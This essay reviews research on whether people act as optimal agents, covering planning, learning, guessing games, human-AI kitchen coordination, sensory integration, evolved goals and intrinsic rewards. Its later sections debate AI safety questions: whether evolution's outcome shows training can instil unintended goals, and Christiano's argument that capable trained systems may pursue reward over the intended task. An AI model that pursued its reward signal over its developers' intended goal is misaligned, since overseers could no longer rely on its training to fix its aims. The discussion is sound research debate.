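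The estimated planning depth of four to six moves is probably too high. Participants described planning less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. The model often keeps searching after its decision is effectively made, and adding a rule that stops the search at that point lowers the estimates. Estimated depth still increases with practice under a range of such rules, so the increase is much more certain than the depth itself. How far people plan also depends on the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* finds that people look about as far ahead as a problem requires. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts an expert who searches about five moves deep with a player of unfamiliar games who searches much less deeply.

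Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the study as a contribution to this debate. The two explanations are compatible. In a memory test, the stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that matter in the game. If they see these features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

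Oversights differ from noisy-optimal slips because a player who hasn't noticed a threat will ignore it even if the whole game depends on it. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could not predict people's moves well without including such oversights in their model. In the model, players miss features at random, so these errors are partly random, but more serious oversights aren't rarer in the way the noisy-optimal rule requires.

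Another experiment tested whether the measure of planning depth changes with thinking time by giving players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players planned deeper when they had more time, but they didn't play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search.

### Learning which airline to choose

In board games, players see the entire position, but in many everyday decisions people first have to find out what their options are worth, so the optimal policy includes exploration, as with the new lunch place. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies a case in which what people learn in one situation is useful in the next.

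In one experiment, 305 people chose among three invented airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. After every choice, they saw whether the flight was on time, and they earned half a cent if it was. Each airline's on-time rate varied from route to route around its own average. In the easiest of four conditions, those averages were 20%, 50% and 80%, and the rates varied little between routes. Someone who has worked out which airline is usually best should therefore try it first on a new route, while watching for signs that this route is an exception.

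People did learn from one route to the next. In the easiest condition, they chose the best airline on 0.29 more flights with each new route, which adds up to 2.6 more flights out of ten by the last route. They improved less when the airlines were more alike or varied more between routes. Khosravi and colleagues compare three kinds of learner to see which would improve at this pace.

- **The no-transfer planner** makes the best possible use of what it learns within a route, but starts every route from scratch.
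- **The full-integration planner** considers 125 hypotheses about the typical punctuality of the three airlines. After each route it updates the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule, and on the next route it plans with all of them, weighted by their probabilities.
- **The limited-sampling planner** updates the same probabilities, but at the start of each route it draws a small number of hypotheses at random. More probable hypotheses are more likely to come up. It then plans the whole route as if the ones it drew were the only possibilities.

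Suppose there are only two airlines, Ascend and Summit, and two mirror-image hypotheses about which is better. After a few routes, a traveller is 80% confident in Ascend. If she integrates fully over both hypotheses, she starts every new route with Ascend. If she draws a single hypothesis for each route, she starts with Ascend on 80% of routes and with Summit on the other 20%. If she draws three and follows the majority, she starts with Ascend on about 90% of routes. As the number of draws increases, her behaviour approaches full integration.

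All three models also include some completely random choices, at whatever rate makes each model fit best. The table shows the results for the 7,600 choices in the easiest condition. Its last column converts the log-likelihood into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the airline the person chose.

| Model | Best log-likelihood | Average probability of the actual choice |
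|---|---|---|
| Limited sampling, 1 draw | −5,717.6 | 47.1% |
| Limited sampling, 3 draws | −5,844.5 | 46.3% |
| Limited sampling, 6 draws | −5,970.1 | 45.6% |
| Limited sampling, 10 draws | −6,028.8 | 45.2% |
| No transfer | −6,062.2 | 45.0% |
| Full integration | −6,207.9 | 44.2% |
| Pure guessing | −8,349.5 | 33.3% |

The single-draw model fits best, and the full-integration planner fits worse than a planner with no transfer. The full-integration planner improves sharply at the start of later routes, whereas people improve gradually. The differences in fit per choice are small but consistent. The single-draw model also fits best in the other three conditions and best predicts people whose data the researchers left out of the fitting. It fits better than a no-transfer planner whose choices become less random with practice, so practice alone doesn't explain people's improvement. It also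 fits better than simpler models that carry over an average for each airline.

These results don't show that people draw a single hypothesis in their heads. The 125 hypotheses came from the experimenters' settings, which participants never saw, although the single-draw model still performed best when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong settings. Even the full-integration planner is not fully optimal, because it maximises on-time flights only on the current route and ignores what trying an airline now could reveal about later routes.

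Models that considered more hypotheses needed more random choices to match people's behaviour. If a researcher had tested only the full-integration planner, people would have looked very noisy. Much of this apparent noise has a pattern that the single-draw model captures. A traveller who starts a route with the wrong belief will keep making related mistakes until the delays change her mind. Under the noisy-optimal rule, each mistake would be independent of the one before.

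### Guessing what others will guess

In the tasks so far, the best action depended on the board or the airlines. When it also depends on other people's choices, an optimal agent needs to predict them, and it can make serious mistakes if it makes the usual assumption that everyone else is also optimal.

In a well-known contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 is never better than 66.7. If all players realise this, nobody guesses above 66.7, and then no guess above 44.4 makes sense. Each further round of this reasoning multiplies the upper limit by two thirds:

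$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n \to 0.$$

After twelve rounds, the limit is below 1. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice, is for everyone to guess 0.

Rosemarie Nagel ran this contest with groups of 15 to 18 people and reported the results in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In the first round, the average guess was about 37 and the median was 33. Nobody guessed 0. Players learned the results after each of the four rounds, and their guesses fell towards 0 over the course of the game.

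Many first guesses were close to 33 or 22, and level-k reasoning explains why. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and guesses anything, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Most of Nagel's players seem to have reasoned at level 1 or 2.

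With an average of 37, the winning number was about 24. Someone who followed game theory and guessed 0 would have lost to everyone who guessed anywhere near 24. An ideal agent who knew the others' guesses would also have guessed about 24. Failing to guess 0 is therefore not in itself evidence of poor reasoning. A guess of 22 alone doesn't show whether a player was unable to think any further or understood the whole argument and correctly expected that others wouldn't follow it.

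Random slips around the equilibrium don't explain these guesses. If everyone else guesses 0, every positive guess loses, and 5 is no better than 50. The noisy-optimal rule would predict many guesses of 0 and an even spread over all other numbers, with no clusters at 33 and 22. In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a more flexible version, quantal response equilibrium, in which players also account for each other's errors. This predicts guesses above 0, because a player who expects errors from others should guess higher. But it gives no particular reason to expect clusters at the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning produce.

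### Cooperating with people in a kitchen

Wrong expectations about other people do the most damage when the players have to cooperate. Suppose an agent in a competitive game expects its opponent to play perfectly, so it chooses a safe move worth 3. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7 instead. In a cooperative game, the agent might choose a plan worth 8 that depends on its partner. If the partner does something else, both get 1. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, which examines whether agents trained only with copies of themselves can work with people.

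The researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The self-trained agents played very well with each other. For comparison, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate them, then trained another agent to work well with that model.

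Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-trained ones. It was better in three kitchens and about equal to the best self-trained agent in the other two. In some kitchens, it did better with a person than two people did together. Its advantage over the self-trained agents was smaller than in simulations with an imitated human, probably because real people learned how those agents behaved and adjusted.

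The failures show where the assumption of an optimal partner goes wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents used only the top pot and waited there uselessly while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until those people gave way. A separate planning agent based its plans on a partner who moved as efficiently as possible, but people were much slower.

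Only the slowness is clearly suboptimal. Walking clockwise is no better than walking anticlockwise, as long as both cooks go the same way. A task can have many optimal joint policies, so knowing that a partner is optimal isn't enough to predict which one they will follow.

The crude human model may have helped merely by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety matters a great deal. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent designed to handle several different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent whose average score with people was higher than the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence is not strong ($p = 0.045$). The convention that an agent learns from playing with itself suited only half of the situations in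 which conventions mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included 73 people.

Training an agent with a variety of high-scoring partners may still not prepare it to work with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, but the person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained only with partners who maximise the score ruins the person's tomato soup. The example also suggests that a game's rules don't fully determine people's goals, because a player can care about things besides the score.

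### Where optimal models do well

People come much closer to the optimum in perception and movement. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge which of two ridges was taller by looking at them, feeling them between finger and thumb, or doing both. People could reliably detect height differences of about 8.5% by touch alone. The threshold for sight alone rose from about 4% to about 20% as the experimenters added visual noise to the picture.

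If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most accurate estimate is an average in which each sense has a weight proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of its typical error. With thresholds of 4% for sight and 8.5% for touch, sight should get a weight of

$$\frac{1/4^2}{1/4^2 + 1/8.5^2} \approx 0.82.$$

With the noisiest picture, the weight given to sight should drop to about 0.15. People's judgements shifted from sight to touch much as this rule predicts. When they used both senses, their thresholds were also close to the predicted ones, which are always lower than the threshold for either sense alone.

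Movement experiments have also found near-optimal behaviour. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy had people quickly touch a small target on a screen to earn points, with a penalty area next to it or overlapping it. Nobody can hit exactly the same spot every time, so the best place to aim depends on how widely a person's touches scatter. People aimed away from the penalty area, and further away when the penalty was larger. They earned close to the maximum possible given their scatter.

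Looking at objects and reaching for them fit the conditions under which the "as if" defence works. People have done both all their lives, with immediate feedback, so they have had ample opportunity to eliminate bad policies. The remaining errors look largely random. However, the randomness comes mostly from the senses and the muscles, whereas under the noisy-optimal rule it comes from the choice between actions whose values the person knows exactly.

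Other researchers doubt that perception is optimal in general. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison list many experiments in which people fell short of the optimum, for example by giving too little weight to how common each possible answer was. They argue that claims of optimality depend heavily on what the researcher assumes about people's noise, their expectations and how much each kind of error matters to them, and that a researcher can often make the claim hold by changing these assumptions after seeing the data. Reward functions that fit any behaviour have the same problem. Rahnev and Denison would prefer researchers to build models that explain good and bad performance together, without asking whether either is optimal. Defenders of optimal models answer that the optimum is still a useful benchmark, because researchers can use a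 measured shortfall to decide where to look for a limitation.

The experiment with the ridges is less vulnerable to this criticism than most. Ernst and Banks measured the errors of each sense separately and used them to predict people's judgements when they used both, so the model had no free parameters. Their result shows that people make nearly the best use of imprecise information. But because they took the errors of each sense as given, they did not test whether sight and touch could have been more precise.

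## Do people pursue the objective that evolution selected for?

In a board game or a paid experiment, the rules define the goal. Elsewhere, a modeller has to work out what people's goals are. Natural selection seems a promising place to look, because people inherited their brains from ancestors who left descendants. Biologists define fitness as an organism's expected reproductive success, including its effects on the reproduction of relatives. If people acted optimally with fitness as their goal, modellers would not need to infer people's goals from their behaviour, or to tell those goals apart from mistakes.

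### What an agent rewarded with fitness would do

Relatives count towards fitness because they carry copies of the same genes. A child carries half of a person's genes, and a niece or nephew carries a quarter on average. An agent that maximised fitness would therefore give up having one child, worth 0.5, if this allowed her sister to raise three more children, worth 0.75, but not if it allowed her sister to raise only one more, worth 0.25.

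A woman who maximised her reproductive success would not have as many babies as possible. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Suppose that in a poor family every birth lowers each child's chance of reaching adulthood by 8 percentage points. With two births, each child's chance is 84% and the expected number of survivors is 1.7. With six births these figures are 52% and 3.1, and with ten they are 20% and 2.0, so she would stop at six. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* looks for this kind of trade-off in three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the clergy were legally required to record births and deaths. In landless families, but not in landowning ones, each further birth added less to the mother's reproductive success.

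So a small family isn't in itself evidence against the model. But in rich countries today, nearly all children survive, even in large families, so the agent would have far more children than most people do. A man with this goal would pay to donate to a sperm bank, since other people would raise the resulting children. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* that nobody with this goal would even eat a cookie unless they were starving, but that is an exaggeration, because one cookie hardly affects anyone's reproduction.

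Ignorance doesn't explain why people use contraception. An ideal agent can be ignorant, like the office worker who didn't know whether the new lunch place was good, but couples who use contraception know what causes pregnancy and use that knowledge to prevent it.

### Do small families pay off later?

Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, suggests that the biggest challenge for a model of human fertility is explaining why births fell so far while living standards rose. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a decline from more than four children per woman to about two. They date biologists' interest in the problem to 1986, when Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children. Many behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction, assumed that people in industrial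 societies don't maximise fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption may partly explain why they studied those societies so little.

Small families may also be a long-term investment. Parents with fewer children can give each of them more education and a larger inheritance, and the richer children might then have more children themselves. But the extra wealth would have to greatly increase how many children they have. If one couple has four children who each have two, the couple has eight grandchildren. A couple with two children can match this only if each child has four.

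In *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (Royal Society, 2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether parents who have fewer children eventually gain more descendants because those descendants are richer. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants. A small family raised the social and economic success of descendants for up to four generations, and the economic benefit was greatest for families that were already well off. But the total number of descendants fell, because the richer descendants did not have enough children to make up for the smaller family.

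The study was observational, so parents who chose small families may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. Four generations is also a short time in evolution. If a rare famine or epidemic killed mostly poor people, wealthier families could still end up with more descendants, and data from twentieth-century Sweden can't rule this out. But anyone who defends the hypothesis now has to rely on a benefit that nobody has observed and that is large enough to outweigh the observed loss of descendants. According to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), the researchers see limiting family size as a strategic choice to improve the social and economic success of children and grandchildren. On that reading, the parents are successfully pursuing a goal other than fitness.

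### Selection without pursuit

In 1992, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. A person with a taste for sugar, like her ancestors, eats fruit because she wants something sweet, without calculating how it will affect her number of grandchildren. Sweetness is therefore a proxy goal, something an organism wants for its own sake because wanting it tended to raise fitness in ancestral conditions.

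Yudkowsky points out that taste buds have not changed in fifty thousand years. Sugar and fat were scarce and critical back then, and people still like ice cream, which contains more of both than anything their ancestors could have eaten.

More generally, a policy gives an action for every situation, but its fitness in an environment depends only on the situations that occur there. For example, one policy might be to eat whatever tastes sweet, and another to eat whatever contains energy. Someone who meets only ripe fruit, honey and bitter leaves would eat the same meals under either policy and have the same number of descendants. The policies would lead to different choices about a diet drink, which is sweet but contains no energy. Our ancestors never encountered diet drinks, so selection could not have favoured either policy because of this difference. With only ten situations that never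 occurred and two possible actions in each, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies would have done equally well.

We thus can't predict what a person will do in new conditions from the optimality of their policy in ancestral ones alone. Their behaviour in new conditions still isn't random. Taste buds, for example, respond to sugar in any food, including new ones. A modeller who knew about the taste for sweetness could therefore have predicted the success of ice cream, while one who assumed that people maximise fitness would have predicted the opposite. Selection continues in the new conditions, but it needs many generations, and diets and contraceptives have changed within one or two.

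### Why not want fitness directly?

Selection should favour an animal that wants fitness itself over one that wants sweetness and status, so Yudkowsky asks in a second essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, why people have any motive other than fitness. An animal can't aim at something it can't represent, and he notes that no human brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

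That can't be the whole answer, because people have always been able to count grandchildren. A person who wanted only to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible would come close to maximising fitness without knowing any biology. Such a goal is also hard to learn from, because the reward arrives decades after the choices that led to it, and only a few times in a life.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn the question into an optimisation problem. They take a particular learner $A$, with whatever limitations it has, and ask which reward function would lead it to the highest fitness:

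$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions the learner could have, and $P(E)$ is the probability that it is born into environment $E$. The history $h$ is everything the learner observes and does during its life in $E$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. To find the optimal reward, a researcher tests each reward function in the same learner over many lifetimes in different environments and keeps the one with the highest average fitness.

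One of the candidate rewards is fitness itself, for example a reward of 1 for each child. The best candidate therefore can't do worse than a fitness reward. Whether it does better depends on the learner, and Singh and colleagues used simulations to find out.

### Liking to open boxes

Their first simulated world is a 6-by-6 grid with barriers that divide it into four connected rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which allows six layouts, and the layout stays the same for the agent's life. A closed box can contain food. After the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats in its life.

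The agent learned by Q-learning. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such reward functions. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps, and closed boxes contained food throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, and there was no food for the first 10,000.

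In the condition with late food, the best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes. It gave −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. Opening a box therefore gave a reward 0.04 higher than doing anything else, even when the box was empty. The best reward function that depended only on eating gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 at every other step.

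An agent with this second reward function gets −0.01 throughout the first half of its life, whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn how to reach the boxes. An agent rewarded for opening boxes learns the route to both of them, and when food finally appears, it only has to learn to eat. It also runs back and forth between the boxes, a trip that takes less time on average than an open box takes to close. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waits beside one box. Over a whole life, the agent rewarded for opening boxes eats more.

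The best reward function also favoured opening boxes when there was food from the start. Some of the other reward functions favoured opening boxes too strongly, and agents opened them even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

Q-learning would find the best policy from a reward only for eating if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging world. The reward for boxes helps because these agents' lives are short. It also reflects the fact that food comes from boxes in all six layouts, and the agent still has to learn where the boxes are in its own world. Singh and colleagues see the same division in animals, where selection captures regularities that hold across generations and learning captures those that hold within one life.

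A simulation like this shows only that a taste for play could evolve. The experimenters chose the 10% closing rate so that running between the boxes would be advantageous, and they decided that rewards could depend on boxes. Observations of animals give the idea independent support. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. They probably didn't learn to enjoy exploring because it once led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection, and a learned pleasure usually fades if the food stops coming, while the appeal of exploring doesn't.

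### When the planner is limited

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave agents various limitations other than a short life and tested whether a different reward could compensate for each. They call the agent designer's own goal the objective reward. In the evolutionary version, fitness replaces the designer's goal.

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a 3-by-3 grid, where walls form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees everything and learns how its world works, but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. If it looks less far ahead, every action seems equally worthless from some squares, and it moves at random there.

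Sorg and colleagues therefore tried adding a second reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same square. This led the bird to search the corridors systematically until a worm came within its planning range. At some planning depths, the extra reward helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. The extra reward didn't help a bird that couldn't plan, because such a bird acted randomly whatever its reward. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the objective reward alone led to optimal behaviour, so no other reward could improve on it.

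In the second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but saw the worm only when they were on the same square. It also could not remember which corridors it had just checked. The table shows how much the bird ate.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 60 |
| Objective reward (eating only) | 0.0000086 | 0.09 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 745 |
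| Unbounded agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. It expected food where it had found food before, so it kept returning to the corridor where it had last eaten, which was the one place the new worm could not be. In the best internal reward, the weight on doing something it had not done recently was almost seven times the weight on eating. With this reward, the bird still expected food in the wrong place, but it kept moving and ate about 65% as much as the unbounded agent.

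A reward that suits one world might fail in another, as the taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Two further experiments by Sorg and colleagues give some evidence on this. In one, the bird's sense of location failed in a dark room. In the other, a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm, and its model of the world could not represent this effect. In both worlds, the best reward included a dislike of places where the bird's predictions had gone wrong. In the windy world, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step with the reward optimised for the dark room, 0.081 with the reward optimised for the windy world, and 0.034 with the objective reward. A proxy goal can therefore work well in an environment that played no part in selecting it, provided that the agent has similar limitations there. These two worlds were very similar, though, and in both of them the bird did best by taking the long way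 round.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that separate goals stop helping as the limits on an agent disappear. This seems right for an agent that is alone in its world, since no goal can get it more food than the policy that gets the most food. It is less certain when other agents can tell what someone's goals are, as the economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s. Suppose a thief can steal something worth 10, and it would cost the owner 15 to punish him. An owner who only adds up costs and benefits will not punish him afterwards, and a thief who knows this will steal. If the owner is known to enjoy revenge, the thief leaves her alone. She is better off because she wants something other than her own advantage, and more computing power would not change that.

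### How economists explain evolved tastes

Economists have approached the same problem by asking why people have utility functions at all. Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that fixed rules for behaviour would fail whenever people faced a gamble their ancestors had never faced. If people instead inherit values for outcomes, such as food or injury, they can learn the probabilities and choose sensibly between new gambles.

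Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) explain why those values attach to things like food and sex instead of to descendants. Singh and colleagues quote them as saying that wanting only descendants would be strictly better for an agent who fully understood "the causal and statistical structure of the world". An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things. Suppose a certain food raises a child's chance of survival from 50% to 55%. A parent would have to compare roughly 1,500 children who ate the food with as many who didn't to detect this difference reliably. No parent can do this, but families that happen to like the food will leave more descendants over many generations, so parents come to favour the food without needing the evidence.

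In both this account and the simulations, proxy goals result from limitations, but the limitations differ. Samuelson and Swinkels's agents lack information, so they would need proxies even with unlimited computing power.

In Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's (2007) model, happiness can vary only within a certain range, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in happiness is too small. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 and people don't notice differences of less than 5. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 berries, two bushes that differ by 30 berries differ by only 3 points, and a forager can't tell which is better. If all of this season's bushes have between 400 and 500 berries, a scale that covers just that range turns the same 30 berries into 30 points.

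The scale then has to move when conditions change. If next season's bushes have between 600 and 700 berries, a harvest of 650 will feel the way 450 does now. Rayo and Becker derive from this that people get used to whatever they have (habituation) and compare themselves with others, whose success shows what is possible. On this account, happiness measures the options at hand so that people can choose between them, and it would measure them less accurately if it permanently recorded how well life was going.

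Robson reached a similar result for a person who chooses between two random options and can feel only two levels of satisfaction, one for options above a threshold and one for options below it. She chooses correctly if the options fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and otherwise has to guess. If the threshold is at the median, both options fall on the same side half the time, so she chooses wrongly 25% of the time. If only one option in ten exceeds the threshold, she chooses wrongly 41% of the time. The best threshold therefore depends on what options are normally available.

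Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) tested habituation and comparison in simulated learners. They added two terms to the reward from a task, one for how the outcome compared with what the agent had expected and one for how it compared with an aspiration level. In a wide range of environments, agents with these terms learned faster and collected more of the task's reward than agents without them, but were less happy. An aspiration level could have helped the student who learned by trial and error. After a first evening of play, she rated playing at 0.5 and studying at 0, so she never studied. If she had aspired to 2, that evening would have felt like $1 - 2 = -1$, her estimate for playing would have fallen to −0.5, and she would have tried studying the next evening.

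Dissatisfaction can also do harm, as the agents did badly when their comparisons were too strong or when they had many similar options to choose from. A larger problem for all these economic explanations is that everyone knew about habituation, comparison and the taste for food before theorists set out to derive them. A theorist who can choose the ancestral environment and the limits on the agent has a lot of freedom to arrive at a known result. The explanations are more convincing when researchers can measure the limit separately, as they can with the smallest difference a person can perceive.

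### Has evolution failed with humans?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether humans count as pursuing fitness. They care because AI developers, like evolution, select a system by one measure, and the developers hope it will pursue the goal they intended. Much of the dispute began with an argument, quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, that when people became able to reason about fitness, they did not begin to eat or have sex for its sake, and instead invented condoms. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) says people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

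Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that critics focus on a detail of the design and ignore how successful humans have been by evolution's measure. Counted by copies of their genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier, extinct intelligent species, and they haven't found any. He also thinks many people consciously want descendants, such as the old nobility with its concern for bloodlines.

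In the discussion below the essay, critics object that selection increases the share of genes whose carriers reproduce more than others, not the total number of genes. Suppose people normally raise 2.0 children each, and carriers of a new gene raise 2.1. But the gene also harms everyone around them, and once the whole population carries it, this harm reduces everyone's number of children by 0.3. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads until everyone has it, and then everyone raises 1.8 children and the population shrinks. A large population therefore doesn't prove that people do what selection favours. Cannell answers that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure, and that selection between groups and species counteracts such genes. His critics think selection at those levels is much weaker.

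Kaj Sotala rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that fitness is a target of selection. He argues that it measures how strongly selection favours a trait. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths survived better than light ones, and when the air became cleaner, light moths did better again. Selection favoured a colour each time, and "fitness" was only a name for the advantage it gave. In humans, selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and people still want all three. He also thinks contraception continues an old practice of limiting family size. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have long had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers, and parents had other, crueller ways to limit their number. Modern couples may be responding to the burden of children much as foragers did.

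This is a good reason to think that human motives have changed less than circumstances have, but fitness is still a poor model of what people choose. The Swedish families responded to costs and opportunities, perhaps from very old motives, and ended up with fewer descendants than they could have had.

Steven Byrnes separates several claims that the others treat as one. He thinks everyone can agree that a process which selects for something need not produce a mind that wants it. Some people know exactly what fitness is and that donating eggs or sperm would increase theirs, but they mostly don't donate. He thinks everyone can also agree that a mind which wants what was selected for is possible, since in a large enough population somebody probably does want to maximise their fitness. Byrnes accepts that humans have so far done much better than complete failure, but he considers evolution too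 different from AI training to show how often training will fail.

Cannell objects that it is unfair to require people to want fitness explicitly, because biologists had no precise concept of it before 1964. In his view, an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could. The objection has some force, but the success of one's family and the number of one's descendants are different goals, and they diverge in the Swedish data. When a couple can't have both, a modeller has to know which one they care about to predict what they will do, and the growth of the human population doesn't show this.

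### Do learners come to want their reward?

If selection shapes a person's reward system and the reward system shapes their goals, the objective can change at either step. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) addresses the second step. It argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and that the learner need not come to want reward itself. Someone who goes out for pizza with friends may be thinking that it will be fun to see them and that the restaurant is close. When the taste of the pizza triggers a reward in the brain, those thoughts grow stronger. A desire for reward itself would grow only if the person had been thinking about reward beforehand.

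Turner says the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't contradict this, because they require the learner to try every action. A person who did that would have tried every addictive drug and would probably be dead. People can also foresee what a drug would do to them. Someone who cares about her dogs may avoid a drug because it would turn her into someone who neglects them, even if she expects it to be extremely rewarding.

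Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that this holds for very capable learners. He argues that if a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will earn at least as much reward as trying to do the task, and more whenever the two differ. Training that favours high reward should then gradually favour systems that aim at reward. He also considers humans weak evidence for Turner's view, since a human brain does much more than search for behaviour that earns reward. Cannell makes the related point that if an agent that plans can predict how a reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, and will normally go and get it.

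Byrnes takes a middle position, that a learner won't necessarily try to maximise its reward. Early in learning, finishing a task and getting a reward nearly always go together, so the learner might come to want either one or both. If it comes to want to finish the task, and can by then foresee which experiences might change its mind, it may deliberately avoid them. Richard Ngo agrees that learners can acquire other goals before they have explored everything, but thinks Turner states the conclusion far too strongly. Turner has since limited the claim to a family of learning methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. People do plan, so the argument applies to them less directly than the pizza example suggests.

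Turner also mentions some evidence against his own position. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. People seem to want some things for the feeling they bring and others, such as their children's welfare, regardless of how those things make them feel. A modeller who knew everything about a person's reward system would therefore still have to find out which of these motives applied to a given choice.

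## What does it mean to be optimal with limited resources?

A modeller who knows exactly what a person wants still can't expect her to follow the optimal policy, because finding it may take more thought than anyone has time for. Herbert Simon raised this problem in papers from 1955 and 1956 and described a simpler procedure, satisficing. The person sets a threshold for what is good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. She may take the second gamble, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the last five.

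How well satisficing works depends on the threshold. Suppose a tenant can view as many flats as she likes, their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each viewing takes 2 points off her result. With a threshold of 80, she accepts one flat in five, so she expects to view five. The flat she takes has an average quality of 90, which leaves 80 after the deduction for viewings. A threshold of 60 leaves her with 75, and a threshold of 95 with only 57.5. The best threshold is 80. If she instead decided in advance how many flats to view and then took the best of them, she could expect 73.7 at most.

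So satisficing can be the optimal policy when searching takes time or effort, and Andrew Caplin and colleagues proved this for a class of problems in 2011. But an agent with unlimited computing power would use the same threshold, because viewing flats would still take time. Simon was also concerned with the time and effort that thinking takes, such as working out how good each flat would be in every situation that might arise over the next few years. An agent with unlimited computing power does this instantly.

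### The best program for a given machine

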